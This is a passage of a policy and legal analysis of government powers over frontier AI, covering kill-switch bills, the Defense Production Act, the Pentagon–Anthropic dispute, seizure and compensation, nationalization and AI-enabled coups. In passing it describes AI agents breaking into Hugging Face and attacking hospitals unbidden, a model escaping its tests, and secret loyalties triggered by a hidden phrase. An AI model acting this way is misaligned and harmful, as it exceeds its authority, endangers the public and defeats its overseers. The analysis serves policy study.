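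The sponsors reply that companies have no legal duty to keep a working shutdown capability, and that the government needs a clear process for emergencies. Lieu's office emphasizes that the response would be graduated, from slowing a system down to shutting it off. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a supporter, compares the bill to brakes, which let people drive faster. He expects that developers who can stop their agents will win customers from those who can't.

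The first two test cases support Thierer's doubt about effectiveness. His worry about a false baseline is more convincing for safety in general than for shutdown, because a company that can't switch off its model would be safer if it met even a modest minimum standard. False assurance is dangerous mainly because officials and the public might rely on a shutdown switch that nobody has tested.

The texts contain the following answers to the two objections.

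| Law or bill | Against false assurance | Against misuse |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | DHS verifies that the company has carried out an order | Proportionality; consultation with two other officials; report to Congress; appeal |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed independent organizations assess the largest developers | Written reasons; hearing with the burden of proof on the government; expiry after 45 or 90 days; court review of final orders |
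| American AI Security Act | The NSA examines the model itself | The developer may release if the review runs late |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new agency monitors models at every stage | An expert advisory board, but the sponsors' summary mentions no appeal |
| EU AI Act | The Commission can evaluate the model itself | The developer normally gets a hearing first and can go to the EU's courts |

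The FRONTIER Act's independent organizations address false assurance most directly, because they would examine a developer continuously and have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. But they would have only limited legal liability for missing one, and developers would hire them, so the rules on conflicts of interest would matter a lot.

The stronger objection to the AI Kill Switch Act as introduced is that officials could misuse it. After an incident, DHS could order a company to suspend an account that the Secretary identifies as likely to break the law or the company's terms of service. An official could try to use this power against a journalist or a political opponent. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, but the bill gives only the company a right of appeal, and the company might not want to fight DHS over one customer.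 An expiry date and a right of appeal for suspended users would reduce this danger without slowing the first response.

Even if Congress rejected the bill, officials could still try to shut models down. The Commerce Department took two models offline with a private letter, no hearing and a doubtful legal basis. The FRONTIER Act is the only one of these bills that is clearly meant to prevent this. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, it would be the exclusive means for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A future Commerce Secretary could still cite a different reason, such as foreign espionage, and send another export-control letter. If Congress passed both bills, it would also have to decide whether DHS could still order a shutdown when a loss of control threatened a catastrophe.

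## Requisition, seizure and compensation

An owner who is ordered to switch off a model still keeps it. A government may want to go further and make the company work for the government, or take its hardware. American law gives the government some powers to do this, which Congress mostly wrote with steel mills and munitions factories in mind, and the Constitution sometimes requires the government to pay compensation.

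### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president direct private industry for national defense. Agencies most often use the Act to issue priority orders, which a company must fill before anyone else's. If the Pentagon placed such an order with an AI company whose cluster was full, the company would have to run the Pentagon's requests first, and the Act would protect it if other customers sued over the delay.

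The president can also make a company accept a contract, and can "allocate" materials, services and facilities, which means deciding who may have how much. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the government used allocation to divide aluminum and copper between military and civilian production during the Korean War. The government has hardly used the power since.

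A separate part of the Act lets officials demand information. The Biden administration used it to make AI companies report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights, under an order that Trump later rescinded. Reporting doesn't take any property from a company, but a government needs to know about a cluster before it can seize it.

Under all these powers, the company continues to own and run its business. The government needs the company's skill and at least grudging cooperation to compel production, but not to stop it. A government that seizes a firm must then run it. The original Act allowed officials to requisition property, but Congress let that part lapse in 1953.

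Officials have occasionally used the Act to stop an activity. In 1951, they banned the manufacture of color television sets to save materials for the war. The Commerce Department's rules still let it order a company not to take specified actions, or cap how much of a service or facility goes to a particular use. An official could try to set the cap for running a dangerous model at zero, arguing that the Act's definition of national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure. But the rules reserve these allocation powers for shortages, and the company could reply that its model's danger does not amount to a shortage. The Act therefore seems a poor basis for a shutdown.

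Most of the Defense Production Act would have expired on 30 September 2026. In early September, Trump signed a stopgap funding law that extended it, as The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) reports. The draft text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the expiry date ten weeks, to 11 December. By contrast, the 2014 and 2019 renewals lasted five and six years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. The Act was still in use on 22 October, when Trump invoked it to support oil production and refining (The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*).

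A longer renewal might come with tighter conditions. In April, a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would extend the Act to September 2031. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the bill would let the president use priority orders only to address a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. Presidents declare national emergencies fairly often, so this limit might not restrain a president determined to act. The annual defense bill, which has carried a renewal before, was still unresolved in mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

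### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government came closest to using the Act against an AI developer in February 2026, when the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude more freely. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had given the department 180 days to make all its AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February, he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the Act unless the company accepted his terms by that Friday.

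Rozenshtein argues that the Act's reach depends on what the Pentagon demanded. It could easily have demanded priority over other customers, but Anthropic wasn't refusing that. A demand for Claude without the two contractual restrictions is harder to classify. The government could say that it wanted the same model on different terms, and the Act lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. Anthropic could answer that it doesn't sell an unrestricted Claude, so the government wanted a new product. By default, the Commerce Department's rules let a company refuse an order for something it doesn't supply. Rozenshtein finds neither argument decisive, though he thinks the broad wording on allocation may favor the government.

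An order to retrain Claude without its built-in refusals would have a weaker legal basis, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could cite the Act's definition of "services", which includes developing critical technology. But courts might hesitate, as a New York magistrate judge did when the FBI wanted to make Apple help unlock an iPhone. That case is only a partial comparison, because the FBI was relying on a much vaguer statute. Anthropic could also claim that its training choices are speech, a question that American courts haven't settled.

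In practice, the Pentagon might have needed both demands. A contract that permits any lawful use doesn't make the model comply, and the government later produced evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency. Only retraining would reliably remove such refusals, and Anthropic's own researchers would be best able to do it. Neither demand would have reduced what Anthropic could do with Claude, so the episode gives little support for using the Act to take a capability away.

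Instead of carrying out the threat, Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and, on 3 March, formally barred its products from Pentagon contracts under two procurement laws. Rozenshtein had already noted that this label was hard to reconcile with the threat, which implied that the military couldn't do without Anthropic's technology. The ban also covers contractors' work for the Pentagon, but Anthropic can still sell Claude to everyone else.

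Anthropic challenged the ban in two courts and got opposite results. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon had unlawfully punished the company for criticizing the Pentagon's views on AI. She blocked the designation under the first procurement law, which she read as requiring the supplier to have a bad motive. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law. It accepted her finding that Anthropic had no bad motive but held that this law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

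The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to block work the military considered authorized. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the evidence included Claude's refusals and Anthropic's statement that one potential operation would violate its terms. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, read the second law as requiring malicious intent too.

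Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicts that the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and appeals courts turn down most such requests.

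If the ruling stands, it could give developers conflicting incentives. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) observes that the government could use FASCSA against other domestic suppliers whose restrictions interfere with its operations. But the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to maintain the ability to shut off their models. A developer with a reliable shutdown switch would be safer for the public, but the Pentagon might consider it a less dependable supplier.

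### Seizing a cluster without a statute

Suppose agents running on a private cluster are attacking hospitals, the owner won't or can't stop them, and Congress has passed none of the shutdown bills. The president sends officials to take over the building. The main precedent is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills because a strike threatened the supply of weapons for the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him the power to do this.

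Courts now rely most on the separate opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential actions by their relation to the will of Congress:

- When Congress has authorized the action, the president's power is at its greatest.
- When Congress has neither authorized nor forbidden it, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome may depend on events more than on legal theory.
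- When the action conflicts with what Congress wants, the president's power is at its "lowest ebb", and he can rely only on powers that the Constitution gives him alone.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category. Congress had written procedures for seizing factories and for dealing with strikes, and Truman had followed none of them.

A cluster seizure would fall into the first category only if an existing statute authorized it. A section of the Selective Service Act of 1948 lets the president take over a plant if its owner refuses certain military orders, but it concerns "articles or materials" for the armed forces, so it wouldn't help the government stop a cluster's output. The Communications Act of 1934 seems more promising, because it lets the president close facilities for wire communication and remove their equipment once he has proclaimed a war or a threat of war. But a data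 center mainly computes, and it would be hard to argue that the cables running into it make it a communications facility.

Without such a statute, the government would argue that its action falls in the zone of twilight, because Congress has never dealt with AI agents that attack hospitals. The owner would argue for the lowest category, because Congress has dealt with seizure in general, keeping a few narrow powers and letting the broad one lapse in 1953. The owner's argument would be much stronger if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, which would make the Act's procedure the exclusive one for catastrophic risks. In *Youngstown*, several justices gave weight to Congress's rejection of a seizure power in 1947. A kill switch bill that expires in committee would be weaker evidence, since bills fail for many reasons.

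A brief seizure to interrupt an attack seems easier to defend than one that lasts for weeks. Once officials had disconnected the cluster, they could ask a judge for a warrant or Congress for authority, and the emergency would no longer justify acting without either. The courts might also rule too late to make a difference. A district judge took three weeks to rule against Truman, longer than the entire 18-day suspension of Fable in June. An appeals court suspended that ruling the next day, and the government held the steel mills until the Supreme Court decided the case on the 55th day.

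### When the government must pay

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation", which usually means fair market value. Part of the Court's reasoning in *Youngstown* was that owners might not be able to recover compensation for an unlawful seizure, which made it more important to stop the seizure promptly. If the government acts lawfully, compensation depends mainly on how it interferes with the property.

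**Appropriation.** The government must nearly always pay when it physically takes private property. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court applied this rule to raisins that a federal program had required growers to set aside for the government. The rule also covers temporary possession. In 1943 the government took over coal mines to prevent a strike, and in *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951) the Court made it pay one company $2,241.26 for losses caused by a wage increase during the takeover.

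**Regulation.** If the owner keeps the property but can't use it freely, courts usually apply the test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978). They weigh the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action. Penn Central lost its claim over the city's refusal to let it build an office tower above Grand Central Terminal, partly because it could still run the station profitably. Owners of movable goods have even weaker claims than landowners. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court remarked that they should expect that new regulation might make their goods worthless.

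**Destruction to prevent harm.** In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the US Supreme Court held that Virginia didn't have to compensate landowners for red cedars it had ordered them to cut down because the trees carried a disease fatal to nearby apple orchards. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Court also held that the government owed nothing for oil terminals in Manila that the US Army had blown up in 1941 so that the advancing Japanese couldn't use them. The government had paid for the fuel and transport equipment that the Army used or destroyed.

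**Banned possessions.** In 2018 the federal government declared that bump stocks, attachments that let a semi-automatic rifle fire almost like a machine gun, were themselves machine guns, and told owners to destroy or surrender them without payment. A federal appeals court rejected the owners' claim for compensation in *McCutchen v. United States* (2021) because the existing ban on machine guns had, in its view, always limited their right to keep such devices. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that bump stocks aren't machine guns, rejecting the reading of the law on which *McCutchen* rests.

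Applied to AI, the four rules give roughly these results:

| Rule | Ordered shutdown | Confiscated cluster | Deleted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriation | No payment, because the owner keeps everything | Market value, or payment for the period of use | Payment if the state keeps a copy for itself |
| Regulation | The main test; a short order probably costs the state nothing | Unnecessary once the state has possession | A possible claim, because the loss is total |
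| Destruction to prevent harm | Supports refusing payment | Helps only if the state scraps the chips in an emergency | The state's best argument against payment |
| Banned possessions | Helps only if an older law already limited the model | The same for the chips, which no such law covers | Could help after Congress passes a ban |

Some of these answers depend heavily on the facts. A developer that objects to a long shutdown would argue that it invested billions expecting to sell the model. But OpenAI publicly rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity before releasing it, so it could hardly claim that regulation surprised it. A shutdown of Astra alone would also leave the company with its other models, much as Penn Central still had its station.

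Deletion is the most uncertain case. Weights on a disconnected drive do nothing until someone runs them, unlike the cedars, which infected the orchards without any human action, so the owner could argue that locked storage would have protected the public just as well. The government would answer, as it did in *Caltex*, that an enemy was about to get hold of the property. This would be convincing if thieves were already inside the developer's network, but much less so if officials only feared a future theft.

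In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. A government that copied a developer's model weights and shared them with competitors could therefore owe substantial compensation, even though the developer still had the weights.

### The price of one site

OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is designed for about a gigawatt of power. In late 2025, Epoch AI estimated that its construction and computing equipment would cost about $32 billion. Suppose, for illustration, that $22 billion of this is computing equipment that loses a fifth of its original cost each year, while the buildings and power supply keep their value. A government would then owe about $28 billion if it seized the site after one year, or about $19 billion if it did so after three.

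The true figure could easily be higher. The Financial Times reported in May 2025 that Oracle planned to spend about $40 billion on chips for Abilene, more than Epoch's estimate for the whole site. Accelerators also sell for more than book value when demand is high, and a court would look at the market price.

Even so, the site is worth far less than the developer. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025, shortly before Epoch's estimate, so $28 billion was less than 6% of the company's value. OpenAI's value has risen since then. Anthropic was worth $380 billion in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026), and more than $900 billion later that year. $28 billion is about 3% of the later figure.

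Taking over OpenAI at its 2025 valuation would have cost nearly 18 times as much as taking the Abilene data center, because OpenAI's investors are paying for its models, staff and expected profits. A government that takes only a building and its chips generally doesn't have to pay for the business that depended on them, but it does if it takes over the business itself. In *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949), the Army had taken over an Omaha laundry for the rest of the war, and the Supreme Court held that the government owed compensation for the customers the company lost.

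OpenAI might not receive any compensation if the government took the Abilene data center. Crusoe developed the buildings with outside investors, Oracle supplies the chips, and OpenAI rents the computing. The closest precedent is *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), in which a company had contracted to buy steel cheaply before the government requisitioned the mill's whole output. The buyer got nothing, because the government had taken the steel and not the contract. OpenAI would have a stronger claim if a court treated its agreement with Oracle as a lease, since a lease is property.

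Paying $28 billion would be difficult but possible for the US government. The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 includes about $30.4 billion for Defense Production Act programs alone, according to the Congressional Research Service. If officials wanted to confiscate every large cluster, the cost would matter more and give them a strong reason to prefer a shutdown order, which leaves most of the loss with the owner.

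### Paid surrender in Australia

Courts award compensation after a government has taken something, but a government can also offer payment in advance so that owners come forward with things it couldn't otherwise find. Australia did this after a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur, Tasmania, in April 1996. Within two weeks, the federal and state governments agreed to ban most private ownership of semi-automatic rifles and of semi-automatic and pump-action shotguns. Owners had about a year to hand them in for a price based on market value.

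Owners surrendered about 640,000 guns in Australia's gun buyback, and the government paid them roughly A$304 million, or about A$475 per gun. A one-year increase in an income tax levy covered the cost. *Do Gun Buybacks Save Lives?* (Leigh and Neill, 2010) estimates that the buyback reduced the number of guns in the country by around a fifth.

Nobody knows what share of the banned guns this was, because several states had no register of rifles and shotguns. In 2016, Australia's criminal intelligence agency estimated that the country had about 250,000 illicit rifles and shotguns. If all of them were banned guns that owners had kept in 1996, the compliance rate would have been about 72%. The true rate could be higher, because some of these guns were certainly stolen or smuggled in later, or lower, because other guns kept in 1996 had probably broken or been handed in at later amnesties.

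A buyback might work reasonably well for accelerators, because they have a market price and officials can destroy them in front of witnesses. Payment would give small owners, whom the state might never find, a reason to come forward. However, owners offered a fixed price hand in whatever is worth least to them. The criminologists Peter Reuter and Jenny Mouzos called Australia's gun buyback "a massive buyback of low-risk guns", and a chip buyback could collect a lot of obsolete hardware while the newest chips kept running. The state would also have to ban new purchases, as Australia did for the prohibited guns, or owners could spend the money on better chips.

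A compliance rate of 72% would also leave more danger with chips than with most guns. If private owners in a country held a million accelerators, they would keep 280,000, enough for 35,000 eight-chip servers that can each run a compressed version of a large model. A buyback makes little sense for weights, because the seller could secretly keep a copy.

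## When the state becomes the owner

When a government takes over a company's dangerous AI capability, someone in the government controls it instead. Whether the public is safer depends on what the new owner can do with it and who can stop them. The US has already tried state ownership of a technology with both civil and military uses.

### Owning the atom, then letting go

The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (Public Law 585) made the federal government the owner of all plutonium and enriched uranium in the country. It transferred title to a new Atomic Energy Commission, with five members appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. Nobody else could own a plant for producing these materials, except a research facility too small to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. The Act's section on inventions also revoked existing patents on inventions useful only for producing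 the materials or using them in weapons. Owners had a right to compensation for the materials and patents they lost.

The Act separated ownership from possession. Hospitals could get material from the Commission to treat patients, and universities could get it for research, but never enough for a bomb. The Commission had to take it back from anyone who ignored the safety rules or used it for an undisclosed purpose. Companies could run the Commission's plants under contract if they accepted frequent inspections. General Electric, for example, ran the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State. Much of the everyday control therefore came from quantity limits, inspections and recalls. Recalls were legally simple because the government owned the material, so the holder had no property right to defend.

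The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let licensed companies own nuclear reactors but required them to lease the fuel, because Congress considered government title to it "essential to the common defense and security". Congress deleted that finding in 1964, according to the legislative notes on CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal law. President Lyndon Johnson called the government ownership requirement "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry" in his *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials* (1964). The *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* (1964) preserved all the government's existing authority to regulate the material. From mid-1973, companies had to own their power-reactor fuel.

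Licensing could replace ownership partly because uranium is easy to track. Inspectors can weigh it and compare the result with the owner's records. Ordinary reactor fuel is also far less enriched than a bomb requires, and in 1964 the government still owned all the American enrichment plants. A company that wanted bomb material would have had to secretly build a large plant of its own. The government continued to own all atomic weapons.

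Model weights have none of these advantages. No fraction of a model is comparable to a hospital's small, safe supply of radioactive material, because anyone with the complete file has the whole capability. The closest equivalent is hosted access. A licensing system for dangerous models would therefore resemble the 1954 arrangement more than the 1964 one, with approved holders guarding the weights.

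The 1946 Act is also weak evidence that a government could take over an existing industry. The Army had built the bomb plants during the war, so the government already owned most of what the Act reserved for it, and Congress was mainly keeping private companies out. By contrast, private investors paid for today's leading AI models, and the developers have customers who rely on them.

### Five ways to take control

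A government could control an AI company by buying it outright or by using one of several options short of that. The table shows how each would normally work.

| Form | Who decides how the model is used | Who can stop it | What the owners keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full nationalization | Officials, or directors they appoint | The government | Compensation |
| Government-run project | The agency in charge | The president, or Congress through the budget | Their companies, unless the law bans rival projects |
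| Minority stake | The company's management | Management; the state only through its other powers | Most of the shares and nearly all the control |
| Special ("golden") share | Management, except for an agreed list of decisions | The state, for decisions on the list | Most or all of the ordinary shares, and the profits on them |
| Contracts and oversight | Management, within the state's conditions | Management, or officials whose approval it needs | The company and its profits |

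*We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that oligarchs shouldn't control it. *The CEO and the Spy* (Higdon) complains that private ownership shields military and intelligence matters from public oversight. *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (Adam Thierer, R Street Institute, 2026) replies that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management in the name of safety or jobs. That history is a reason to be suspicious of such calls, but it doesn't show whether AI is more dangerous than earlier technologies. Full nationalization would probably need a new law and cost far more than seizing a data center. It would fully disarm the former owners only if they handed over every copy of the weights.

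**A government-run project.** The government could instead build its own models, perhaps with private contractors, as it built the atomic bomb. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* describes proposals modelled on the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation that has produced electricity since the 1930s. Advocates want the government to help manage computing, power and data, along with models for purposes such as defense and codebreaking. Such a project would add another owner of powerful models and leave private ones in place, unless Congress also banned them, as it did in 1946 with private plants that could make enough fissionable material for a bomb.

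The Trump administration has taken stakes in 41 companies, according to a Cato Institute count reported in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The largest is in the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025, the Commerce Department agreed to provide up to $8.9 billion for roughly 10% of the company, using money Congress had set aside to subsidize American chip factories. Intel said the government would be a passive owner, with no board seat, and would vote with the board on most matters. The government also gave up some of its existing leverage. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* explains that the department sped up Intel's subsidy payments and released the company, as far as the law allowed, from its grant obligations.

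The government gained much more say over U.S. Steel without taking a large shareholding. The administration demanded a golden share before it would let Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. The share reportedly lets the government block certain decisions, such as moving the company's legal home abroad, cutting planned investment or relocating jobs.

In June 2026, Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). The Financial Times reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested that each leading developer give the government a 5% stake, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026). In November, Trump said it was "probably not too late" to take a stake in Nvidia as well, though Mint's *‘Maybe I should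 do it’* reported no decision.

A 5% shareholder can't withdraw a model or dismiss the chief executive, so Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) overstates the government's power when it describes such plans as nationalization. The stake may also give the government a reason to avoid either step. At OpenAI's October 2025 valuation of $500 billion, 5% would be worth $25 billion, so a suspension that halved the company's value would cost the government $12.5 billion. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute compares a government with such investments to a referee who has a personal stake in the teams.

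Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own 50% of the major AI companies, according to HeadTopics' *Global AI Regulation and Control Measures Under Scrutiny*, an unsigned news summary. The shares would go into a $7 trillion fund that paid everyone in the US $1,000 a year and could block harmful decisions. For about 340 million people, the payments would total about $340 billion a year, almost 5% of the fund. The government would have power over the companies, but every voter would have a small financial reason to oppose a long suspension of their operations.

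A golden share seems better suited to removing a dangerous capability, because the government doesn't need any of the profits. Kim mentions proposals for vetoes when public safety is at risk. A well-drafted share could require official consent before a company publishes a model's weights, which it can't undo. But a veto works on decisions that managers submit for approval. It wouldn't have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face, because nobody at OpenAI had decided that they should.

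Convergence Analysis, an AI policy research group, uses "soft nationalization" to mean a gradual increase in government control that leaves the companies in private hands. Under this approach, officials might place permanent inspectors inside a developer, approve its senior appointments or require permission for large training runs. The Cairo Review's opinion article on nationalization predicts that the US will proceed in stages. The government would first demand information about models and clusters, then attach conditions to training and release, and later bring developers into classified work and claim some of their computing capacity. The government would consider a full takeover only if these steps failed or a crisis occurred.

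The same article predicts that China will steer its developers rather than seize them. Beijing can already influence them through model registration, public contracts and access to state-supported computing, and a takeover might drive away the researchers it needs. The atomic laws give this approach some support, since the Commission kept its power over nuclear fuel after it stopped owning the fuel. Similar power over an AI company would depend heavily on accurate records of who had copies of the weights and how they were using them.

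### Staff, know-how and suppliers

Whichever form a government chooses, it can't own the people who know how to build the models. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* gives the view of jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a leading AI company. It is one person's judgement, and the main scenario is invented, although it starts from the Pentagon's real dispute with Anthropic.

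In the scenario, the government makes Anthropic produce a version of Claude without its refusals. The work takes twice as long as usual because employees stop working late and start documenting everything to protect themselves. Three or four senior people then leave within a month. Investors worry about political interference, and the company struggles to pay for the computing capacity it has already ordered. The government rescues it in return for board seats. More staff and customers leave, and the government ends up controlling a company whose models have fallen behind.

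Each step is plausible, but a story that assumed weaker reactions could easily end differently. The claim about people is easier to support. California generally doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and many of the most valuable researchers are already rich enough to quit. The author adds that much of their knowledge is tacit, meaning they can use it but couldn't fully write it down for a new owner. Meta hired leading researchers with enormous pay packages, but the author judged in early 2026 that it still hadn't caught up with the best American developers. The author, as a former insider, might overrate the importance of insiders, and Meta's difficulties could have other causes.

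How much these losses matter depends on what the government wants. If it wants to keep building the world's best models, losing the staff could defeat the purpose. If it only wants to take one dangerous model away from its owner, it needs just enough help from them to find all the copies. Even then, engineers who leave keep skills that the government can't confiscate.

The atomic program had the same problem with knowledge. In 1979, the US government persuaded a judge to temporarily stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, which Howard Morland had compiled from public sources. The government dropped the case within months, after similar information appeared elsewhere, and the magazine published the article. The government had controlled nuclear material for 33 years, first as its owner and later as its regulator. This hadn't given it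 control of the ideas, though it did make them much harder for a private reader to use. A leaked training method would be easier to use, because accelerators are on sale.

Dependence on suppliers also limits how much control ownership gives the state. The 1946 Act let the Commission take over uranium deposits, so it could control almost every stage of production inside the US. An American government that bought OpenAI would still depend on computing that OpenAI rents from other companies, including Oracle, and on chips that Nvidia designs and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures, mostly in Taiwan. The government could put pressure on the American suppliers but could hardly nationalize factories in Taiwan.

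The insiders' leverage may not last, because developers are trying to automate their own research, as jhallard acknowledges. A company that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers is hard to coerce. If its laboratories were largely automated and 15 executives ran it, it would be more like an ordinary defense contractor, and a government could take it over without losing much. Automation would also remove people who might have refused to help the government misuse the company.

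### Could a small group use it to seize power?

The main objection to state ownership centers on the loss of people who can refuse to cooperate. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that seizing power has always required the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, and that advanced AI could make much of this cooperation unnecessary. It describes three ways this might happen. A leader might replace staff with AI systems that obey him personally. Someone might build a secret loyalty into systems that others then trust. Or a few people might have exclusive access to advanced capabilities, such as hacking or strategic planning.

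State ownership makes the third route easier if it brings the best models under one chain of command. It could also make the first easier, because an official who can give orders to a laboratory can ask it to change whom the models obey. Anthropic owned Claude, so it could refuse to let the Pentagon use the model for mass surveillance. The government punished the company for refusing, but if the director of a state laboratory refused, the government might replace them with someone more willing.

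The argument doesn't show that private ownership is safe. Davidson and his co-authors worry about company executives as well as presidents and generals, and an executive who controlled the only model of its kind could follow the same routes. But a government already has an army and a police force, so the argument is strongest when a transfer also gives it a capability that other institutions lack. The argument is still theoretical, since nobody has yet carried out such a coup, and its strength depends on how far AI can replace people who refuse to cooperate.

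The Pentagon's recent purchases of stakes in companies are a modest test of the usual argument for state ownership, that public bodies answer to courts, legislatures and elections, while Altman and Musk answer mostly to shareholders. *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes* (Press, 2026) concludes that the purchases probably had no legal basis. The White House budget office had asked Congress to authorize such purchases, but the Pentagon began making them without that authority. Courts would ordinarily have no chance to object, because the companies that receive the money don't want to sue and outsiders usually can't. A competitor for a Pentagon contract might be able to sue, but nobody has tested this.

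As the steel seizure case showed, courts protect owners from a forced transfer. They give the public less protection from a transfer that the owner welcomes. An AI company that gave the president special access in return for a rescue might never be sued for it. A citizen could sue over how the government later used the model, but only after learning of that use.

Congress is responding slowly. The Senate's version of the 2027 defense bill would let only one Pentagon office take stakes and would cap how much it can invest. DeHaven expects the Democrats who won Congress in November to investigate the existing stakes in 2027, almost two years after the first of them. That may be soon enough to deal with a bad investment, but it would be far too late to stop someone who could use a model against political opponents within days.

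The Atomic Energy Commission's record is also mixed. It was a civilian body, and an active congressional committee oversaw it. But it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and by the 1960s critics were accusing it of lax rules on radiation and other hazards. Separate agencies did not take over its two roles until 1975. A state AI company that judged the safety of its own models would have the same conflict of interest.

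### Dividing control, auditing it or destroying the model

The 1946 Atomic Energy Act made a civilian commission responsible for atomic material and gave the military a committee that could object to its decisions. If the two couldn't agree, a military secretary could take the dispute to the president, whose decision was final. The armed forces later gained custody of nearly all the weapons but still needed presidential authority to use them, as President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* explains. This division protects the public from a reckless general but does little about a reckless president, so some of the control would have to lie with people the president can't dismiss.

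The 1946 law let the president remove commissioners for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. Since 2020, the Supreme Court has repeatedly weakened such protections for agency heads. A stronger design might require consent from a court or a committee of Congress before anyone used a model for domestic surveillance or an attack.

Engineers can build part of this division into the technology. They can encrypt the weights and split the key among five holders so that it takes any three of them to unlock the model. This protects a stored model, but once the model is running, the operator's servers hold the usable weights and the other keyholders can't easily see what it is doing. Leaving several competing developers in private hands also divides control, and Davidson and his co-authors favor sharing powerful capabilities among independent groups. However, thieves have more places to steal from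 when there are more holders.

**Independent audit.** In 1954, Congress created an Inspection Division to check on companies and the Atomic Energy Commission's own employees, but the inspectors worked for the Commission. An auditor of a state-owned model should report to Congress and see the complete record of the model's use. It should also test the model for hidden loyalties, although the tests could easily miss a loyalty that only a secret phrase triggers. Much of the work would be classified, so the auditor would need access that the executive branch can't withdraw. Even a good audit can only warn of misuse, so somebody must also be able to stop it.

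Deleting a model means that neither the company nor the government can use it. Countries that join the Chemical Weapons Convention must similarly destroy their stockpiles rather than pass them to a more trusted owner. Deletion is the best answer to the fear of a coup, provided that officials don't secretly keep a copy. To check this, independent witnesses would have to watch the government's servers as carefully as the company's. But deletion also deprives defenders of the model, while rivals abroad would keep their own models. A government worried about a foreign attack might reasonably prefer to keep a model that finds flaws in its hospitals' software, under divided control and with an outside auditor.

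State ownership makes more sense when the problem is the owner than when it is the model. A state can replace an owner who threatens to attack power stations or sells access to criminals. But if a model escapes from its tests and attacks outsiders without being told to, the state inherits the same model, perhaps with fewer of the engineers who understand it.

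## Finding and switching off the hardware

A shutdown order takes effect only when someone stops particular machines. If the developer complies, as Anthropic did in June 2026, its own engineers do this. Stopping a dangerous system is harder when its owner can't or won't do it. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the power to such a system quickly.

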